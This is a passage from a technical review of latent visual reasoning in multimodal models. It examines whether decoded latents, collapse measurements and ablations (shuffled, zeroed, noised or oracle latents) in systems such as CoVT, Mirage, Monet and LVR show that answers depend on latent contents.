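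SSIM ranks them the same way. For simplicity, let the whole picture be one window, with the usual constants $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. The true picture and the average picture both have a mean of 0.65, so the brightness terms cancel. Their variances are 0.2275 and 0.2025, and their covariance is 0.2025, which gives

$$\frac{2(0.2025) + 0.0009}{0.2275 + 0.2025 + 0.0009} \approx 0.942.$$

A picture with the wrong route scores 0.781. The second decoder therefore averages $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.781 = 0.934$, slightly below the average picture's score.

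### Decoding shuffled latents

A simple control corrects this ranking. It is an original construction for this problem, not an established test of visual latents. The researcher decodes each latent and scores the picture as usual, then shuffles the latents among the test examples, decodes them again, and scores the new pictures against the same references. Only the difference between the two average scores counts as evidence about the latents. If $D$ is the decoder, $z_i$ the latent for example $i$, $c_i$ any side information, $x_i$ the reference picture and $s$ the score, the difference is

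$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(D(z_i, c_i), x_i\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(D(z_{\pi(i)}, c_i), x_i\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the random shuffle. The side information stays with its own example, so whatever it contributes is present in both scores.

In the invented maze, a shuffled latent matches the correct route about half the time:

| Decoder | SSIM, own latents | SSIM, shuffled latents | Difference |
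|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws the average | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0 |
| Draws a route, 70% correct | 0.934 | 0.890 | 0.044 |
| Draws a route, always correct | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.110 |

The decoder that ignores its latents now ranks last. The control would also reveal the problem in the earlier depth-map example, where the same latent correctly placed the cups in front for two different pictures. Swapping identical latents changes nothing, so the difference would be zero.

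In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct pictures that people imagine, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose a closely related measure called neural dependence. It is the score with the correct brain data minus the score with data from another trial. They describe it as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data. They also recommend a stricter version in which the other trial comes from the same category, because a system that recognizes only the category would still show a difference in the ordinary version.

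Shuffling latents between mazes of different sizes raises the same concern, because the difference in score may reflect only the size or the walls. In Latent Sketchpad, a researcher could avoid this by swapping the latents of the first and last drawings of the same maze. These drawings differ only in the path, which is longer in the last one, so a difference in score would show that the latents carry information about the path. Scoring only the squares on the path would help, since they cover too little of the picture to change SSIM much. Even if the latents carry that information, the model's answer might not depend on it.

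Another option is to replace the input with random noise, as *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang et al., 2024) did for brain data. It trained and ran reconstruction systems on noise to measure how well the generator could score without any brain signal, and one system reached an SSIM of about 0.15. *BrainBits* also compressed the real brain data from about 14,000 measurements to 50 numbers. With this input, the same system kept all of its original SSIM and 95% of its score on a measure of similar meaning, so its detailed pictures needed little information from the brain. For a decoder that is already trained, shuffled latents have an advantage over noise. They are the kind of input it normally receives, whereas it may fail on noise simply because noise looks nothing like a latent.

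### Recovering the question from the latents

Reconstruction can also serve as a check while a model is in use. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, start from the idea that if a latent state represents a question faithfully, it should be possible to recover the question from it. Their system, ReLAT, works only with text and goes through four steps for each question:

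1. The model reads the question and generates 16 latents. Each is a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens in its vocabulary.
2. The same model tries to reproduce the question from the latents.
3. The error passes back through the latents and adjusts a small set of temporary weights. The program repeats the cycle 16 times.
4. The adjusted model answers the original question, and the program then discards the temporary weights.

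The loss for a question with tokens $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and latents $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(q_k \mid \mathcal{E}, q_{<k}).$$

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, ReLAT raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3%. LatentMAS, a latent method without such a check, solved five fewer problems than ReLAT, for an accuracy of 56.7%. Across five benchmarks of maths, code, science and medicine, ReLAT averaged 67.1% and LatentMAS 61.1%. ReLAT's AIME result depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The best of four settings gave 73.3%, and the others gave between 53.3% and 63.3%. ReLAT also took about 19 minutes per problem, compared with seven for the unmodified model.

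A control trained to reproduce the question directly, without passing the error through any latents, scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 63.3% for ReLAT. Passing the error through the latents therefore seems to help, but this doesn't show what the latents contain.

The formula shows one reason for doubt. When the model predicts each token, it also receives all the earlier tokens of the question, $q_{<k}$. It can guess many words from these and from its general knowledge of language. The paper doesn't report how often the question is recovered. It also doesn't compare the loss with the loss when the latents come from another question, which would be the text version of the shuffled-latent control.

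The model also writes its final answer from the original question, not from the latents or the reconstructed question, so the improvement must come through the adjusted weights. Good reconstruction might make the model pay closer attention to the question without making its latents a reliable record of its reasoning.

Even perfect recovery of the question would reveal little about the reasoning, because latents that only copied the question would pass the test without containing any progress towards an answer. In a maze, such latents would preserve the walls, which layout consistency measures, without showing a route. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction isn't sufficient for correct reasoning, but they consider it necessary. That seems too strong when the model can still access the question. In the earlier problem about Ann's brother, a latent that held only his current age,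 18, would be useful for the next step even though nobody could recover the question from it.

### Why a poor picture does not prove that the latent is empty

Sometimes the decoder limits reconstruction quality. When Mayo and colleagues gave the generator the true latents for each photo, as if the translation from brain activity had been perfect, the SSIM of the system described above only rose to about 0.3. Someone who saw the original score without knowing this limit might wrongly blame the latents. Shirakawa and colleagues found a similar limit when they fed true features into the two diffusion-based systems. The pictures had the right general content but didn't closely resemble the originals, whereas an older method using different features recovered the originals well.

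The choice of decoder can affect reconstruction quality even when the features stay the same. Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network with 19 layers. By adjusting pixels directly, they could recover recognizable pictures up to about the 11th layer. They reached the 13th layer with a generator that favoured image-like structure but wasn't trained on natural photos, and the 15th with one that was. They conclude that the deeper layers keep much of the information about the picture. The trained generator may also have added details of its own, so comparing reconstructions made from the right and wrong features would be useful here too.

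Removing all of a decoder's built-in assumptions about images doesn't solve the problem. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) used only a weak assumption, that pictures should be smooth. When the researchers gradually removed it, random fine-grained patterns dominated the pictures and made them harder to interpret.

Another difficulty is that generated latents may differ from the features the decoder was trained on. As an extreme case, suppose a model generates the correct features for a drawing but with the sign of every number reversed. These latents contain the same information as the correct features, since multiplying them by −1 would restore the originals. An unmodified decoder might still produce an unrecognizable picture from them, while the model could use them if its later layers had learned the reversed format.

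A researcher with an illegible drawing should therefore first decode the true features for the same maze. If that picture is also poor, the decoder is at least part of the problem. If it is clear, the researcher should next train a new decoder on generated latents, or a small classifier that predicts the next move from them. The classifier should receive no other information about the maze, and the researcher should test it on new mazes with both correct and shuffled latents. If the classifier does better with the correct latents, they contain information about the route that the drawing did not show. If it does not, the route may be missing from the latents, or the classifier may be too simple to find it.

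## What does it mean when latents collapse?

A route may be missing from a latent because the model generates almost the same latents for every maze, which is called representation collapse across inputs. Collapse can also happen across steps, when the latents within one block become nearly identical and each adds little to the one before it. Many models show both kinds of collapse.

Collapse is about what the latents contain, while latent bypass is about whether the answer depends on them. The names are easy to confuse because Luo and colleagues call latent bypass "Mental Simulation Collapse."

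### Measuring collapse

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. To compare whole blocks, Viveiros and colleagues join each block's latents end to end into one vector.

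They ran ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet on 300 examples from VisCoT, a dataset of images with boxes around the region that matters for each question. For each example they computed the oracle latents with the system's own recipe and compared them with the latents the model generated. They used four measures:

- *Similarity among generated latents* is the average cosine similarity between the generated latents of two different examples.
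- *Similarity among oracle latents* is the same average for the targets. It shows how alike the latents would be if the model predicted them perfectly.
- *Retrieval* ranks all 300 oracle latents by their similarity to a generated latent and checks whether the matching one comes first, or in the top ten.
- *Unrelated preference* is how often a generated latent is closer to one generated for an unrelated example than to its own target.

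| Model | Similarity, generated | Similarity, oracle | Match comes first | Match in top ten | Unrelated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.3% | 6.9% | 99.0% |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 99.6% |
| LanteRn, supervised | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.3% | 5.7% | 100% |
| Monet, supervised | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.0% | 2.7% in top five, 7.0% in top ten | 100% |
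| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.96 | 2.0% | 2.7% in top five, 7.0% in top ten | 100% |
| Chance | – | – | 0.3% | 3.3% | 50% |

In ILVR, LVR and LanteRn, the generated latents are much more similar to one another than their targets are. Retrieval is poor for every model, but above chance. LVR's matching target ranked first in 10 of 300 cases, compared with one expected from guessing, and every model placed the matching target in the top ten more often than chance. The latents therefore seem to keep a little information about the particular example.

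### Why high similarity alone proves little

Monet's oracle latents, which serve as its training targets, have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, higher than that of the latents it generates. The high similarity among generated latents therefore doesn't show that the model failed to reproduce varied targets. The targets only have to prepare the model to produce the right words, so they may differ in small ways that affect the model's output but hardly change the cosine. Still, the generated latents rarely match their own targets, so Monet's low retrieval scores remain a problem.

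Latents can be similar and still carry different information. Suppose a latent has two numbers, and the model generates (10, 1) for mazes where the safe route starts by going right and (10, −1) for mazes where it starts by going down. The cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, the same as LanteRn's, but the second number always shows the first move. Subtracting the average latent, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

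If the oracle latents are (0, 1) and (0, −1), the two generated latents have a similarity of 0.98 with each other, but each has a similarity of only 0.10 with its own target. The unrelated preference is therefore 100%, although no information is missing. Retrieval is still perfect, because each generated latent's similarity with the wrong target is lower, at −0.10. Poor retrieval is therefore a more worrying sign than poor results on the other two scores. But even retrieval can fail without loss of information, for instance if the model reverses the sign of the second number.

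The same thing happens in real models. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* averaged the latents in each LVR block on 697 questions from BLINK. The averaged latents had a mean similarity of 0.991 for pairs of questions from different tasks and 0.996 for pairs from the same task. A linear classifier could still identify the task from the averaged latent 99.9% of the time. It did equally well with the hidden state from before the first latent, so the latents may only be carrying forward information about the task that was already in the hidden state.

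The results are worse for information about the picture. The same paper tested 2,048 pairs of images that differed by one edit, which changed a colour, removed an object, or swapped shapes or positions. The question stayed the same, and the edits changed the correct answer in 81% to 86% of pairs. LVR's averaged latents moved by a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of less than 0.0005. For comparison, two BLINK questions from the same task are about 0.004 apart. In a separate test, ordinary changes such as brightness, rotation and cropping produced a distance of about 0.0008. Averaging can hide a change in just one or two latents, but these results suggest LVR's latents barely reflect details that decide the answer.

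Another way to measure collapse is to count the independent directions in which the latents vary. On BLINK, four directions accounted for 90% of the variation in LVR's latents, compared with 428 for the vision encoder's patch vectors. On VisCoT the figures were 51 and 404, so the severity of the collapse depends on the data.

### Collapse from one step to the next

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning*, Li and colleagues compared latents across inputs and across steps. They tested Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, which included reading tables and finding small details in photos. They tested Mirage on its own planning mazes. At each position, the latents were very similar across questions, even when the tasks had little in common. The similarity increased towards the end of the block.

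Within a block, LVR's latents were nearly identical from the second step on, and Monet's by about the fifth. Mirage's varied little throughout. The hidden states during written reasoning were far less similar to one another, which suggests that the model's state changes more when it writes a word than when it generates another latent.

Some of this similarity could come from a component that all latents share, like the 10 in the example above. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* checked this for neighbouring latents in LVR. Their raw similarity was 0.89, against 0.48 for neighbouring positions in ordinary text. Subtracting the average gave 0.82 and 0.52. Whitening, which also rescales the data so that every direction varies equally, gave 0.61 and 0.10. The shared component explains part of the similarity, but LVR's latents remain much more alike than text positions after either correction.

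Li and colleagues also tested directly what Monet's latents contain. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the image regions that the latents should describe, and gave the model the latents without the image. Monet did worse than a text-only guessing baseline, but answered 76.7% correctly when given the image. The test is small. Monet also hadn't been trained to answer from latents alone, so the latents may have contained some information in a form it couldn't use in this setting.

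### Could the later latents be holding a finished result?

The latents in *Render-of-Thought* also become nearly identical after a certain point, but Wang and colleagues offer a more benign explanation for this collapse across steps. They suggest that the model has done the main reasoning by then and reached a "saturation plateau", where the remaining latents keep the result available for the answer.

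Their results with different numbers of latents give this some support. On GSM8K-Aug, accuracy was 37.8% with 32 latents, 36.2% with 64 and 32.1% with 256, so the extra latents evidently added no useful reasoning. Accuracy fell to 11.4% with 16 latents and 1.9% with eight, which could mean that the model was still reasoning at those points. But both scores are well below the 26.2% of the model trained to answer directly, so the shorter blocks probably also disrupted the model in some way other than leaving its reasoning unfinished.

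Collapse is harder to see as benign when the model fails. Wang and colleagues found large blocks of nearly identical latents in problems that the model got wrong, and they interpret these blocks as repetition that doesn't advance the reasoning. A similarity matrix alone evidently can't distinguish a model that has reached a result from one that is stuck.

Other measurements could help distinguish the two explanations. If the later latents hold a result, they must differ between a problem whose answer is 18 and one whose answer is 21, and a classifier should be able to read the result from them. Wang and colleagues show that latents are similar within individual problems, which doesn't establish whether they differ between problems. For Monet and LVR, it looks less likely that the later latents hold a result, because they also become more alike across questions. A researcher could also copy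 the first latent of the plateau into all the later positions. If the answers stayed the same, the later latents would be adding nothing new, though they might still be holding a result.

### What causes collapse?

One proposed cause is pooling, the averaging of many patch vectors into a few targets. Suppose every patch vector consists of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $d$, and the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to $c$. The similarity between averages of $n$ patches is then roughly

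$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2/n}.$$

If $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 1$ and $\lVert d\rVert^2 = 4$, two single patches have a similarity of 0.2, while two averages of 16 patches have a similarity of 0.8. Real patches from the same picture are related, so the effect should be smaller. The oracle latents fit this pattern. LanteRn averages features and its oracle latents have a similarity of 0.60, while ILVR selects features and its oracle latents have a similarity of 0.33. But the two systems differ in other ways, and averaging can't explain why the generated latents are so much more alike than the targets.

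Errors that build up during generation could explain some of that gap, since a mistake in the first latent can affect all the later ones. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the correct latents for the first few steps and let it generate the rest. Six correct latents raised the seventh's similarity to its target slightly, from 0.430 when LVR generated the whole block to 0.478. Even the first latent, which has no earlier latents to affect it, reached only 0.484.

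*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* ran a similar test with blocks of 16 latents. On BLINK, the average similarity to the targets rose from 0.21 to 0.42 when the model was given four correct latents, and to 0.61 when it was given eight. These averages appear to include the supplied latents, which match perfectly. Without them, the average for the latents the model generated itself is about 0.23 in both cases. Supplying correct earlier latents therefore hardly improved the later ones.

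A simpler explanation is that the model is uncertain and predicts something close to the average target. With squared distance as the alignment loss, the average of the possible targets is the safest guess, as the average maze was for the decoder in the previous section. If the oracle latents have equal lengths and an average similarity of $s$ to one another, their mean has a similarity of about $\sqrt{s}$ with each of them. For LVR, $s$ is 0.22, so $\sqrt{s}$ is about 0.47. A model that always generated the average block would therefore match its targets about as well as LVR does, at 0.43 to 0.50. The comparison is rough, because the 0.22 comes from whole blocks and the 0.43 to 0.50 from single positions. LVR's retrieval scores also show that its latents are not completely constant.

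Latents may drift further once the alignment loss ends. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared latents across 100 questions from V* and found that ILVR's varied clearly after its first training stage but were nearly uniform after the second, which relaxes the alignment. Luo and colleagues describe a mechanism that could keep latents uniform. Once the answer stops depending on the latents, the text loss sends back little signal to make them distinct again.

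Drift can't be the whole explanation, because LanteRn's latents had a similarity of 0.98 before reinforcement learning began, when training still included the alignment loss. Visual targets seem to help in some systems. *VITAL* (2026), which describes a model for medical images, found that every pair of steps had a similarity above 0.97 when the model was trained only on the task. Adding visual targets lowered the similarity between the first and fourth steps from 0.974 to 0.887, but the similarity between the second and third was still 0.957.

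Guo and colleagues also built a system, MVH, whose latents collapse much less. Its training uses 20 targets per block: ten are averages over the whole picture and each cell of a three-by-three grid, and ten combine patches relevant to the question with related patches elsewhere. MVH's latents had an average similarity of 0.68 across inputs, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same study. When the question changed but the image didn't, the question-related latents also changed more than the ones that cover the picture. Since half of MVH's targets are plain averages, pooling doesn't have to cause severe collapse. It may matter more whether the targets divide the picture consistently. During reinforcement learning, an extra loss term keeps MVH's latents close to those of the supervised model, and they stay varied. Even so, replacing MVH's latents barely affected its accuracy,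 so preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that a model will use its latents.

### What collapse looks like through a decoder

If latents have collapsed, a decoder that receives only those latents should draw nearly the same picture for every input. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. LanteRn's oracle latents, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, are about 0.89 apart, while its generated latents, at 0.98, are only 0.20 apart. A decoder trained on the oracle latents would have learned to draw different pictures for the larger differences, and would probably turn the smaller differences between generated latents into slight changes of shade or outline. The shared picture might be a blurred average, or it might be unrecognizable because the generated latents are also far from the targets.

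An inspector who looked at only one example could easily miss collapse across inputs. If the decoder always drew the route "right, right, down, down", the drawing would look correct for any maze with that solution. The inspector could find the problem by decoding the latents for 20 mazes with different routes and comparing the drawings. With collapse across steps, the drawings for successive latents or blocks would stop changing even as the written moves continued through the maze.

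Varied drawings rule out collapse only if the decoder, unlike CoVT's depth decoder, receives no side information. A decoder trained on the generated latents could also learn to magnify small differences between them, turning (10, 1) and (10, −1) into two clearly different routes. Those drawings would be informative, but they wouldn't show how small the difference between the latents was.

The drawings in *Latent Sketchpad* are good evidence against collapse on its maze task. They almost always kept the layout of the particular maze, and most mazes had a drawing with a valid route. The decoder receives only the latents and never trained on mazes, so nearly identical latents could not produce such different and accurate pictures. The latents' cosine similarity might still be high, since most mazes share large areas of white floor.

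This result doesn't carry over to models that generate six to 12 pooled latents. Latent Sketchpad generates a vector for each position in the picture, so it can record where each wall is, and it keeps its alignment loss until training ends. The mazes are also simple and closely resemble the training data, and the sketches became less reliable on even slightly larger mazes. Photos of crowded streets vary far more than mazes, and a model with eight pooled latents has much less room to record them.

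## Do answers depend on the latents?

A latent that varies with the picture and decodes clearly may still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test this by replacing the latents while keeping everything else fixed. In most existing systems, the answer depends on having something in those positions, or only on the boundary markers around them, but rarely on the latents' contents.

CoVT is a useful first case because separate decoders can turn most of its latents into masks and depth maps. In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang and colleagues replaced CoVT's visual tokens while the model answered questions from CV-Bench. The benchmark's 2D questions cover counting and position, and its 3D questions cover depth and distance.

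| What CoVT received | CV-Bench-2D | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tokens | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| The first token repeated | 76.26% | 80.83% |
| Matched noise | 74.65% | 79.17% |
| Zeros | 58.97% | 69.00% |
| Pure noise | 21.39% | 19.00% |

Matched noise consists of random numbers with the same average and spread as the numbers they replace, while pure noise isn't adjusted this way. Neither contains any information about the photo, yet pure noise lowers CoVT's score by more than 50 points and matched noise lowers it by less than two. The missing information therefore can't explain most of the drop from pure noise. The 3D questions offer two choices, so a model that had lost only depth information could still get about half of them right by guessing. CoVT's score of 19% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, probably because the vectors were on a scale that its layers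 couldn't process.

Matched noise still produced about 43 more wrong answers over the 2,638 questions in the two halves of the benchmark. The latents' contents may therefore have a small effect, but this is hard to tell without a significance test.

According to the appendix, the researchers replaced the vectors that enter the network at CoVT's special tokens, whereas the decoders use the final hidden states. In between, attention can bring depth information from the photo into those positions, even if they started out as noise. The test therefore shows that the input vectors matter little, provided their scale is right, but the depth information added later could still matter. Replacing only the input vectors also explains why repeating the first token left both scores exactly the same. If all the tokens of one kind share an input vector, copying the first one over the others changes nothing.

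Luo and colleagues altered the hidden states themselves on 100 questions from V*. For many questions, this barely changed the probability of CoVT's answer. Altering the written reasoning clearly lowered that probability for a substantial share of the questions.

### What each replacement can rule out

| Replacement | What it keeps | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latents, put back | Everything | Whether the replacement procedure itself disturbs the model |
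| Zeros or pure noise | The number and position of the latents | If accuracy holds, the model doesn't need the contents; if it falls, the strange input may be to blame |
| Matched noise | Also the usual average and spread | A fall can't be due to the overall scale |
| Latents from another example | Also the structure of real latents | A fall suggests that the model needs information about this example |
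| The first latent repeated | One genuine latent | Whether the differences between latents matter |
| Skipping the latents | Only the boundary markers | If accuracy holds, the model needs neither the contents nor the extra steps |
| Oracle latents | The format, with correct contents | A rise shows that the model can use better latents than it generates |

A single replacement is informative if it doesn't lower the score. If a model solves as many mazes with zeros as with its own latents, it can't need the information in those latents to reach that score. A drop in score has several possible explanations, so it needs a comparison with a gentler replacement, as with CoVT's two kinds of noise. A higher score with oracle latents is easier to interpret, because an input that only confused the model would be unlikely to improve its answers.

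### Discrete depth tokens

The clearest evidence that answers depend on intermediate steps comes from a system whose steps are not continuous. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B to produce a depth map before answering. They tested both models on 372 questions, each asking which of three to five labelled points in a photo was nearest to the camera.

The researchers tried two formats for the depth map. In the continuous version, the model learns to generate vectors close to an image encoder's features of the map. In the discrete version, it generates 100 tokens from a fixed codebook, much as it generates words. The codebook comes from a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses pictures into discrete codes and can turn those codes back into pictures. They also trained each model to answer without a depth step.

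| Model and format | No depth step | Own tokens | True depth map | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, continuous | 76.68% | 74.46% | 74.73% | 72.58% |
| Qwen, continuous | 58.87% | 68.55% | 67.74% | 67.20% |
| LLaVA, discrete | 76.68% | 77.69% | 78.76% | 68.82% |
| Qwen, discrete | 58.87% | 71.24% | 80.64% | 51.34% |

With discrete tokens, Qwen's accuracy fell by 19.9 points when the tokens were random and rose by 9.4 when they came from the true depth map. Filling all 100 positions with the same token gave 58.87%, the same score as the model without a depth step, so all of the 12-point improvement seems to depend on what the tokens contain. Random tokens did worse than identical ones, which makes sense if the model relies on the depth map even when it is wrong.

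Continuous vectors improved Qwen's score by 9.7 points, but replacing them with random vectors still gave an improvement of 8.3 points. The true depth map gave no improvement. The continuous depth step didn't help LLaVA.

One possible technical explanation is that the answer drew on results computed before the vectors were replaced, since models usually cache intermediate results for earlier positions. When the researchers reran the continuous Qwen model with the cache switched off for the depth step and the answer, it scored between 69.35% and 69.62% whether it used its own, random, repeated or true vectors.

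The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using discrete tokens, because the discrete version had 100 tokens, while the best continuous versions had four vectors for Qwen and 64 for LLaVA. Four vectors may be too few to show which of five points is nearest, even when they come from the true depth map. LLaVA's continuous vectors also may not have been trained to represent depth. The paper describes a loss on them, but an appendix gives its weight as zero for the reported model.

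Still, Qwen's discrete tokens come closer to allowing faithful inspection than any of the continuous latents in this study. The VQ-VAE's decoder could display them as a depth map, and the answer depends on them. A stricter test would insert the depth map of a scene where a different point is nearest and check whether the model chooses that point.

### Mirage's losses under zeroing

Mirage seems to provide evidence that answers depend on the latents in a continuous system. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 400 planning mazes, and on the depth questions after training it with depth maps as helper images.

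| What Mirage received | Mazes | Depth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Its own latents | 76.25% | 26.08% |
| The first latent repeated | 75.75% | 26.61% |
| Oracle latents | 75.00% | 25.00% |
| Noise matched to its own latents | 76.25% | 22.85% |
| Pure noise | 74.75% | 18.82% |
| Zeros | 51.50% | 8.06% |

Mirage solved 99 fewer mazes when its latents were set to zero, a drop of about a third. But replacing them with matched noise caused no drop, and using latents computed from the true helper image gave no benefit. If the latents had held a route that Mirage needed, noise should have been as harmful as zeros.

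*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning* (Li et al.) found a similar pattern on maze planning. Mirage's results changed little when the researchers replaced its latents with matched noise. The results dropped sharply only when the researchers set the second-stage model's latents to a near-zero value, and the model then started repeating itself. Getting stuck in repetition would make the model fail a maze regardless of what its latents contained.

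The fall on the depth questions, from 26% to 8%, is weaker evidence that answers depend on the latents, though it looks more dramatic. With equal numbers of questions offering three, four and five points, guessing would score 26.1%. Mirage scored no better than that with its own latents, so it had no useful depth knowledge to lose. The scoring program counts unreadable answers as wrong, which is probably how the score fell so far below guessing.

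*Ablate-to-Validate* also covers Mull-Tokens, a system whose latents are meant to hold any kind of intermediate information, visual or not. On two benchmarks of perception and spatial reasoning, none of the replacements changed its accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

### Wrong pictures, empty latents and correct ones

LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet start from picture-based targets, though their later training lets the latents drift. Viveiros and colleagues replaced these models' latents with zeros, noise, or latents computed from a region of an unrelated image. In other tests, they skipped the latents or supplied oracle latents. The table gives accuracy on VisCoT, the main source of training data for all of these models except ILVR.

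| Latents | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, supervised | LanteRn, after RL | Monet, supervised | Monet, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 62% | 73% | 78% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| Unrelated image region | 64% | 73% | 78% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 79% | 82% | 41% | 85% |
| Skipped | 60% | 78% | 79% | 82% | 78% | 83% |
| Oracle | 63% | 77% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 86% |

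For every model, at least one uninformative replacement scores no more than a point below the model's own latents. Oracle latents raised LVR's score by four points, but skipping the latents raised it by five. For Monet after reinforcement learning (RL), oracle latents added three points and replacing the latents with zeros added two. Poor latents can't be the only problem, because correct ones hardly helped.

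Testing only one replacement can be misleading. The supervised version of Monet scored 76% with its own latents and 41% with zeros, but 78% with no latents, so the drop with zeros doesn't show that it relied on them. On GQA, a test of questions that require several steps, Monet scored 70.2% with its own latents and 69.8% with latents from an unrelated image, but only 33.8% with zeros and 33.1% when it skipped them. On those questions, it needed latents that looked normal, but they didn't have to come from the right image.

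The researchers also checked whether a model's own latents ever clearly beat every replacement. They compared answers to the same questions across 18 combinations of model and benchmark and found no significant case. This standard is hard to meet, particularly on the two smaller benchmarks, which have 265 and 191 questions, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected there. On VisCoT, which has 3,000 questions, replacing ILVR's latents with zeros significantly lowered its accuracy, by 2.9 points, but replacing them with latents from unrelated images raised it by 1.3 points.

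On BabyVision, a set of synthetic puzzles, the supervised Monet scored 36.3% with its own latents and at most 31.1% with any replacement. But always choosing the most common option would have scored 38.5%, so this is weak evidence of useful visual reasoning.

Li and colleagues went further with Monet, giving it the same vector at every latent position of every question. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 on HRBench-4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The result fits their 30-question probe, described earlier, in which Monet couldn't answer questions about the relevant image region from its latents alone.

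### Comparing latents with written reasoning

An intervention on text can have a much larger effect. CapImagine, a system by Li and colleagues, describes the imagined view in words, such as what a close-up of an object would show. When the researchers had another language model rewrite these descriptions so that they led to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%.

The comparison with Monet is not quite fair, because the rewritten text supported a wrong answer while the constant vector given to Monet favored no answer. Luo and colleagues tried to treat the two kinds of reasoning more equally. They ran Mirage, SkiLa, CoVT and Monet on 100 questions each, from different benchmarks, and recorded the complete responses, including the latents. Then they altered either the visual blocks or the written reasoning by removing blocks, shuffling them, or replacing them with blocks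 from another example. They fed the altered response back to the model and measured how much probability it still gave to its original answer.

The probability of the right answer is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. If altering the latents reduced that probability from 95% to 60%, the model would still answer correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't change. Even by this measure, most changes to the visual blocks had little effect, while the same changes to the text usually lowered the probability more.

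For three of the models, the researchers removed only the text between visual blocks. Removing all the text would have been unfair, because the last part often states the answer, as in "Therefore, the answer is B". Monet produces a single visual block, so it has no text between blocks, and the researchers removed all of its reasoning text. Its removal result therefore exaggerates the importance of the text.

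For Mirage, they also plotted the log-probability of each answer after the change against its original value and fitted a straight line:

| Change | Slope, visual blocks | Slope, text | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.87 | 0.59 | 39 |
| From another example | 0.94 | 0.92 | 100 |
| Shuffled | 0.93 | 0.68 | 39 |

If the change had no effect, every point would lie on a line with slope 1. Luo and colleagues take a lower slope to mean more damage, but slope is an imperfect measure. Suppose the line is $y = a + sx$, where $x$ is the original log-probability and $y$ the new one. With $s = 1$ and $a = -2$, every answer would become only $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ times as likely, even though the slope is the same as it would be with no effect. With $s = 0.59$ and $a = 0$, an answer with a log-probability of −1 would become more likely. The average change in log-probability is more informative,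 and by that measure too, altering text does more damage in most conditions. Mirage's slopes for blocks from another example are nearly equal, so they provide almost no evidence of a difference for that change.

This method can also miss the latents' influence, because some of the written steps in a recorded response come after the latents and may already include what the latents contributed. Suppose Mirage generates latents that show a hole in the centre square and then writes "the centre is a hole". Removing the latents at that point would change little, because the sentence is still there, even if the model wouldn't have written it without them.

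Luo and colleagues altered the first visual block in Qwen2.5-VL trained with Mirage's recipe, then had the model regenerate everything after it. The model's accuracy, normally 52%, did not fall, but 15% to 17% of its final answers changed. Some must have gone from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Latents can therefore influence answers in ways that accuracy doesn't show. But a changed answer doesn't necessarily reflect the latent's contents, since any disturbance can lead a model to write different text and reach a different answer.

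### Keeping only the boundary markers

If the contents of a latent block matter so little, the block's benefit must come from something else. Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the contents from that of the boundary markers around them. They tested MVH, ILVR and Monet, each at two stages of training, on V*, two versions of HRBench, and MME-RealWorld-Lite. They designed MVH to give its latents the best chance of holding useful visual content, using targets that cover both the whole picture and details relevant to the question.

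Replacing the latents' contents with zeros, noise or fixed vectors lowered average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, and by at most 1.3 points for MVH and ILVR. Zeroing the vectors of the boundary markers lowered accuracy by 58.5 points for MVH after supervised training and by 65.1 points for ILVR after its first stage. On V*, these models got stuck opening one latent block after another. Monet and the second-stage ILVR lost less than two points when their boundary markers were zeroed.

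The researchers then looked at questions that a model answers correctly in normal use but gets wrong when it is prevented from opening a latent block. They let the model generate the opening marker, closed the block immediately, and measured the share of these questions it still got right. The table gives this share, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Model and stage | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
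|---|---|---|---|---|
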